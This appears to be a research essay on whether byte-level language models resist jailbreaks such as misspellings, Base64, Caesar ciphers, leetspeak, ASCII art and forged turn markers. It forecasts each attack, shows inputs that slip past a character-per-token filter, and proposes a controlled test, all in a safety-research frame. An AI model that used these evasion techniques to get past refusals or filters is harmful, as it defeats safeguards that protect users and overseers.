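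Bolmo is the clearest case. Its designers trained the boundary predictor to place boundaries where Olmo 3's tokenizer does, and it matches them with more than 99% accuracy. Bolmo also keeps the old table of token vectors and, at every byte, adds the vector of the longest token that ends there. At the end of the misspelling "doctro", that token can't be "doctor", so Bolmo loses a familiar vector, much as a token model does.

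In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B in a similar way and looked at where the patch boundaries fell. The model consistently ended a patch just before a space. When they put spaces between the letters of a word, it ended a patch after every letter, and when they deleted characters, including spaces, it no longer ended patches in sensible places. Penalizing boundaries at spaces reduced the accuracy lost to noise from 19.6 to 14.5 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on clean text from 72.9% to 58.5%.

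Learned boundaries can fall in odd places even without noise. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) shows an H-Net that splits "checking" after "ch" and puts "ecking" in the same patch as the next word, "the". The paper's own version, which gradually raises the target patch length during training, kept "checking" whole.

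So patches do bring back a soft form of tokenization, and noise can disturb it. But a token model looks up a fixed vector for "ro" without access to its letters, while a patch's vector depends on its bytes and the surrounding text. If the boundaries fall at spaces, "doctro" is still one patch with the same six letters as "doctor", and the encoder can learn to give the two similar vectors. BLT's boundary rule, rather than any measurement, suggests that it might do worse here, because it cuts more often where prediction is hard and a misspelling is hard to predict.

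### How well byte-level models read noisy text

Tokenizers seem to make character noise more harmful. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that models with very different designs got worse at nearly the same rate when words were missing, but at different rates when characters changed. They trace this to the tokenizer, because one wrong character makes it split the surrounding word differently, which disturbs the token sequence far more than losing a whole word. Altıntaş and colleagues observed a related pattern in their 14 models, where noise tended to do more harm with tokenizers that keep whole words together than with those that use smaller pieces.

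Direct comparisons don't consistently favor bytes, even though they are the smallest pieces. Most use HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, so guessing gives 25%. The noise added to the text consists of spaces between letters, deleted characters, repeated characters, random capitals and text entirely in capitals.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, used programming problems instead. They made five altered versions of each problem, for example by changing the indentation or rewording the description, and scored the model on its worst result among the five.

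| Comparison | Tokens: clean | Tokens: altered | Bytes: clean | Bytes: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, trained from scratch, 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters | 49.0% | 27.7% | 54.9% | 31.6% |
| Bao and colleagues, converted from Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% | 54.1% | 71.2% | 50.6% |
| Bao and colleagues, converted from Qwen 3 4B | 73.6% | 58.2% | 69.7% | 48.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues, programming, trained from scratch, 7 billion parameters | 32.9% | 14.9% | 26.2% | 18.7% |

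On programming, the byte-level model solved fewer of the original problems than the token model but more of the altered ones. Most of its advantage came from changes to formatting, such as spaces and indentation, which aren't much like a disguised request. A third model, which trained mostly on tokens but read only bytes during the test, gives a fairer comparison because it matched the token model's 32.9% on the original problems. It scored 19.1% on the altered versions, so reading bytes seems to have helped even when general ability was about equal.

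The HellaSwag results need an adjustment for guessing. A robustness score, which the H-Net paper proposed, gives the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives the noise:

score = 100 × (noisy accuracy − 25%) / (clean accuracy − 25%)

For Dang and colleagues' models, this comes to 11 for tokens and 22 for bytes. The H-Net paper reports 22.2 for a token model and 42.8 for its best byte-level one. Both comparisons clearly favour bytes, but the models performed very badly. With characters deleted, the closest of these tests to a typo, Dang and colleagues' byte-level model scored 28.7% and the token model 26.6%, both only slightly better than guessing. The difference was largest for text in capitals, where the byte-level model scored 39.7% and the token model 29.6%.

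Bao and colleagues' converted models showed the opposite result. The score fell from 59.7 to 55.4 for the Llama pair and from 68.3 to 53.4 for the Qwen pair. However, even the token models in this study read noisy text far better than either of the models Dang and colleagues trained from scratch. Llama and Qwen had much more pretraining, which presumably included many typos. Enough training on such text may largely make up for a tokenizer's weaknesses, and a byte-level model that inherits a tokenizer's boundaries may gain little from reading bytes.

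Another set of HellaSwag tests can't settle the matter. *Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) tested five small models with the same five kinds of noise, but all of them read bytes, and their scores under noise ranged from 26% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Training on noisy text gives a more useful comparison for the dispute about safety training. Bao and colleagues took the Llama token model and a version converted to read bytes but still write tokens, and trained both on altered HellaSwag passages. Average accuracy under noise rose from 54.1% to 57.2% for the token model and from 53.3% to 59.0% for the converted one. The token model ended up slightly ahead on deleted characters, repeated characters and random capitals. But on spaced-out letters it stayed at 46.6%, while the converted model improved from 48.8% to 56.1%. Wider training therefore helped with most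 kinds of noise without a new tokenizer, but the tokenizer seems to have limited the gains on spaced-out letters. The experiment tested reading, and it is unknown whether refusals would follow the same pattern.

### Better reading helps both sides

A model has to recognise a disguised request as harmful in order to refuse it, and it has to understand the request in order to answer it. Improving how a model reads altered text makes both easier.

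Reading bytes should mostly help defenders when a request is lightly misspelled. A misspelled dangerous word would look more like the original to the model, which should make a refusal more likely. Attackers would gain little, because current models already understand such requests well enough to answer them.

When a request is heavily disguised, reading bytes may help the attacker more. GPT-3.5 withstood Base64 attacks in 2023 because it couldn't read Base64. Attacks using Huang and colleagues' invented codes worked best at moderate difficulty and failed when the model could no longer understand them. If a byte-level model can read harder codes, the most effective codes may be harder too. Bolmo's score on letters within words is a reason for concern, since a model that handles individual letters well should also find it easier to undo a letter cipher.

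Several of the strongest attacks also asked for an encoded reply, and a model that writes one character at a time might make fewer mistakes encoding it. Nobody has measured this on harmful requests.

### Attack by attack

The forecasts for retokenization and for images and audio follow directly from how these models work. The others are inferences that assume the byte-level model has had the same safety training as the token model.

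| Attack | What a byte-level model receives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | Exactly the same bytes | Disappears for attackers who send text |
| Typos and respelled words | Mostly the original letters, perhaps in different patches | Weaker |
| A letter added to get past a guard | The original word with one extra byte | Weaker if the guard reads bytes |
| Best-of-N on text | Newly scrambled spelling each time | Needs more attempts |
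| Leetspeak | Some original letters, with digits among them | Probably a little weaker |
| Base64 and letter ciphers | Bytes that hide every word | Remains, and could get stronger |
| Codes made of ordinary words | Ordinary words | Remains |
| ASCII art | Rows of punctuation and spaces | Remains |
| Forged turn markers | Plain text, unless the software converts it | Real markers are easier to protect, but imitations still work |
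| Image and audio attacks | Pixels or sound | Unchanged |

Retokenization is impossible in a model that reads bytes, because UTF-8 encodes each sequence of characters as only one byte sequence. An attacker who runs an open-weight model could still override its boundary predictor to group bytes into unusual patches, though one who can only send text could not. This would be the same attack applied to patches instead of tokens, and it might or might not get past a refusal.

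Misspellings should be somewhat less effective against models that read bytes, because retokenization showed that broken tokens alone can undermine refusal, and the fragmentation studies found the damage concentrated in the dangerous words. But the letters would still be wrong, and safety training would still have included few such misspellings. Bolmo might improve least, since it cuts text almost exactly where the old tokenizer did. Guards are a simpler case because a byte-level classifier can learn to find "idiot" in "hidiot", where its letters remain in order, without learning every way a tokenizer might split the altered word.

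Best-of-N would still work to some extent even if the model could read scrambled spelling perfectly, because sending the same plain request repeatedly sometimes works and the image and audio versions of the attack don't depend on a text tokenizer.

Base64 changes the bytes themselves. In the stop-sign question, the first three bytes (87, 104 and 97) become 86, 50, 104 and 104. A byte-level model therefore has to decode the hidden words, just as a token model does. Decoding may be easier for the byte-level model, because token boundaries often fall inside Base64's four-character groups.

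The same applies to a Caesar cipher. Turning "train" into "wudlq" raises every byte by three, and a model that sees single letters can use that pattern directly. A tokenizer would cut "wudlq" into pieces that have no fixed relation to the letters of "train". A byte-level model could therefore be easier to attack with a cipher if safety training doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests written that way.

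Reading bytes changes nothing for codes made of whole words, such as "to bad day", because they are ordinary text in both bytes and tokens. A byte-level model still receives the lines of an ASCII drawing one after another, so it has to work out which characters sit above each other.

Whether a user can forge a turn marker depends on the software around the model. Zheng and colleagues' models reserve vocabulary entries for special markers, separate from the 256 that represent bytes. If the software turns user text only into bytes, users can't type a real marker. But models also respond to text that merely looks like a turn boundary, and reading bytes wouldn't change that.

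### A filter that counts on tokens

Defenders can also use a tokenizer's difficulty with disguised text. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) proposed a filter that divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. The ratio is lower for coded text because tokenizers split it into shorter pieces than ordinary English. In one of their examples, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character text into 128 tokens (4.8 characters each), and the same text in a Caesar cipher into 294 (2.1 characters each).

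The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, leetspeak and reversed text. Using the cut-off that best separated plain from disguised text for each of four tokenizers, it classified 99.7% to 99.9% of prompts correctly. It worked on passages as short as about three tokens. Perplexity alone, measured with three small models, did not separate the two groups clearly.

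Those accuracy figures make the filter look slightly better than it is. Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the cut-offs on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Also, five in six of the prompts were disguised, so an overall error rate of 0.2% could mean that the filter blocks as many as 1.2% of ordinary prompts. The filter detects disguise rather than harm, so it would block a Base64 request for a train ticket just as it would block a dangerous one.

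The filter would also miss many of the inputs at issue in this dispute. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the cut-off is 2.92 characters per token. "I would like to see a doctro." has 29 characters and 9 tokens, an average of 3.2, so it passes. "To bad day" also passes, with 10 characters and 3 tokens, an average of 3.3.

A byte-level model produces no tokens to count, so its developers would lose a check that adds almost no compute to a token-based model. The loss is small, because they could run any existing tokenizer on the prompt just to get the count. Zychlinski and Kainan already do something similar by adding GPT-2's tokenizer to tell Chinese and Arabic apart from disguised English, which also has few characters per token.

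Patch length might serve as a replacement in some designs. BLT cuts more often where text is hard to predict, so Base64 should produce unusually short patches. A model that mostly cuts at spaces would give a weaker signal for a Caesar cipher, which leaves the spaces in place. These are guesses from the boundary rules, and nobody seems to have tried patch length as a filter with either kind of model.

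### A nearly matched pair

The main obstacle to testing this has been the lack of two models that differ only in how they read text. Training such a pair from scratch is expensive, and comparing unrelated models would mix up the effect of bytes with differences in size, data and safety training. Bolmo is a byte model made from a known token model, and it keeps that model's central transformer, so comparing the two removes most of those differences.

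It may also be possible to give both models the same safety training. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions, subtracted the weights of the base model, and added the difference to the matching layers of Bolmo:

new Bolmo = Bolmo + (trained Olmo 3 − base Olmo 3)

Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training, compared with 66.9% for the trained Olmo 3. A researcher could do the same with a version of Olmo 3 that has learned to refuse, then send that version and the resulting Bolmo the same plain, misspelled and encoded requests.

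Refusals might not transfer as well as instruction-following did. The researcher would first have to check that both models refuse undisguised harmful requests equally often. If they don't, training both on the same refusal examples would be more reliable. The researcher should also train the token model on the extra text that Bolmo was trained on, because practice with letters could affect the results. Minixhofer and colleagues have already trained the base model this way.

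A harder problem is that Bolmo copies the tokenizer's boundaries. If misspellings got past both models equally often, the reason could be that letters matter more than tokens, or that Bolmo still cuts words as the tokenizer did. A third model could separate these explanations if it used the same transformer but dropped the old token vectors and placed its boundaries at spaces. Minixhofer and colleagues report that a larger encoder can generally replace the token vectors without loss of performance, so building this third model looks feasible.

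Another pair to compare is Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a chat model, and the byte-level student that Bao and colleagues trained to imitate it on prompts for general assistance. The student reads bytes and writes tokens, so a test could change how the model reads without changing how it writes. It matches its original less closely than Bolmo does, scoring 54.6% on MMLU compared with 59.7%, so some of its failures to answer a disguised request might only mean that it hadn't understood the request.
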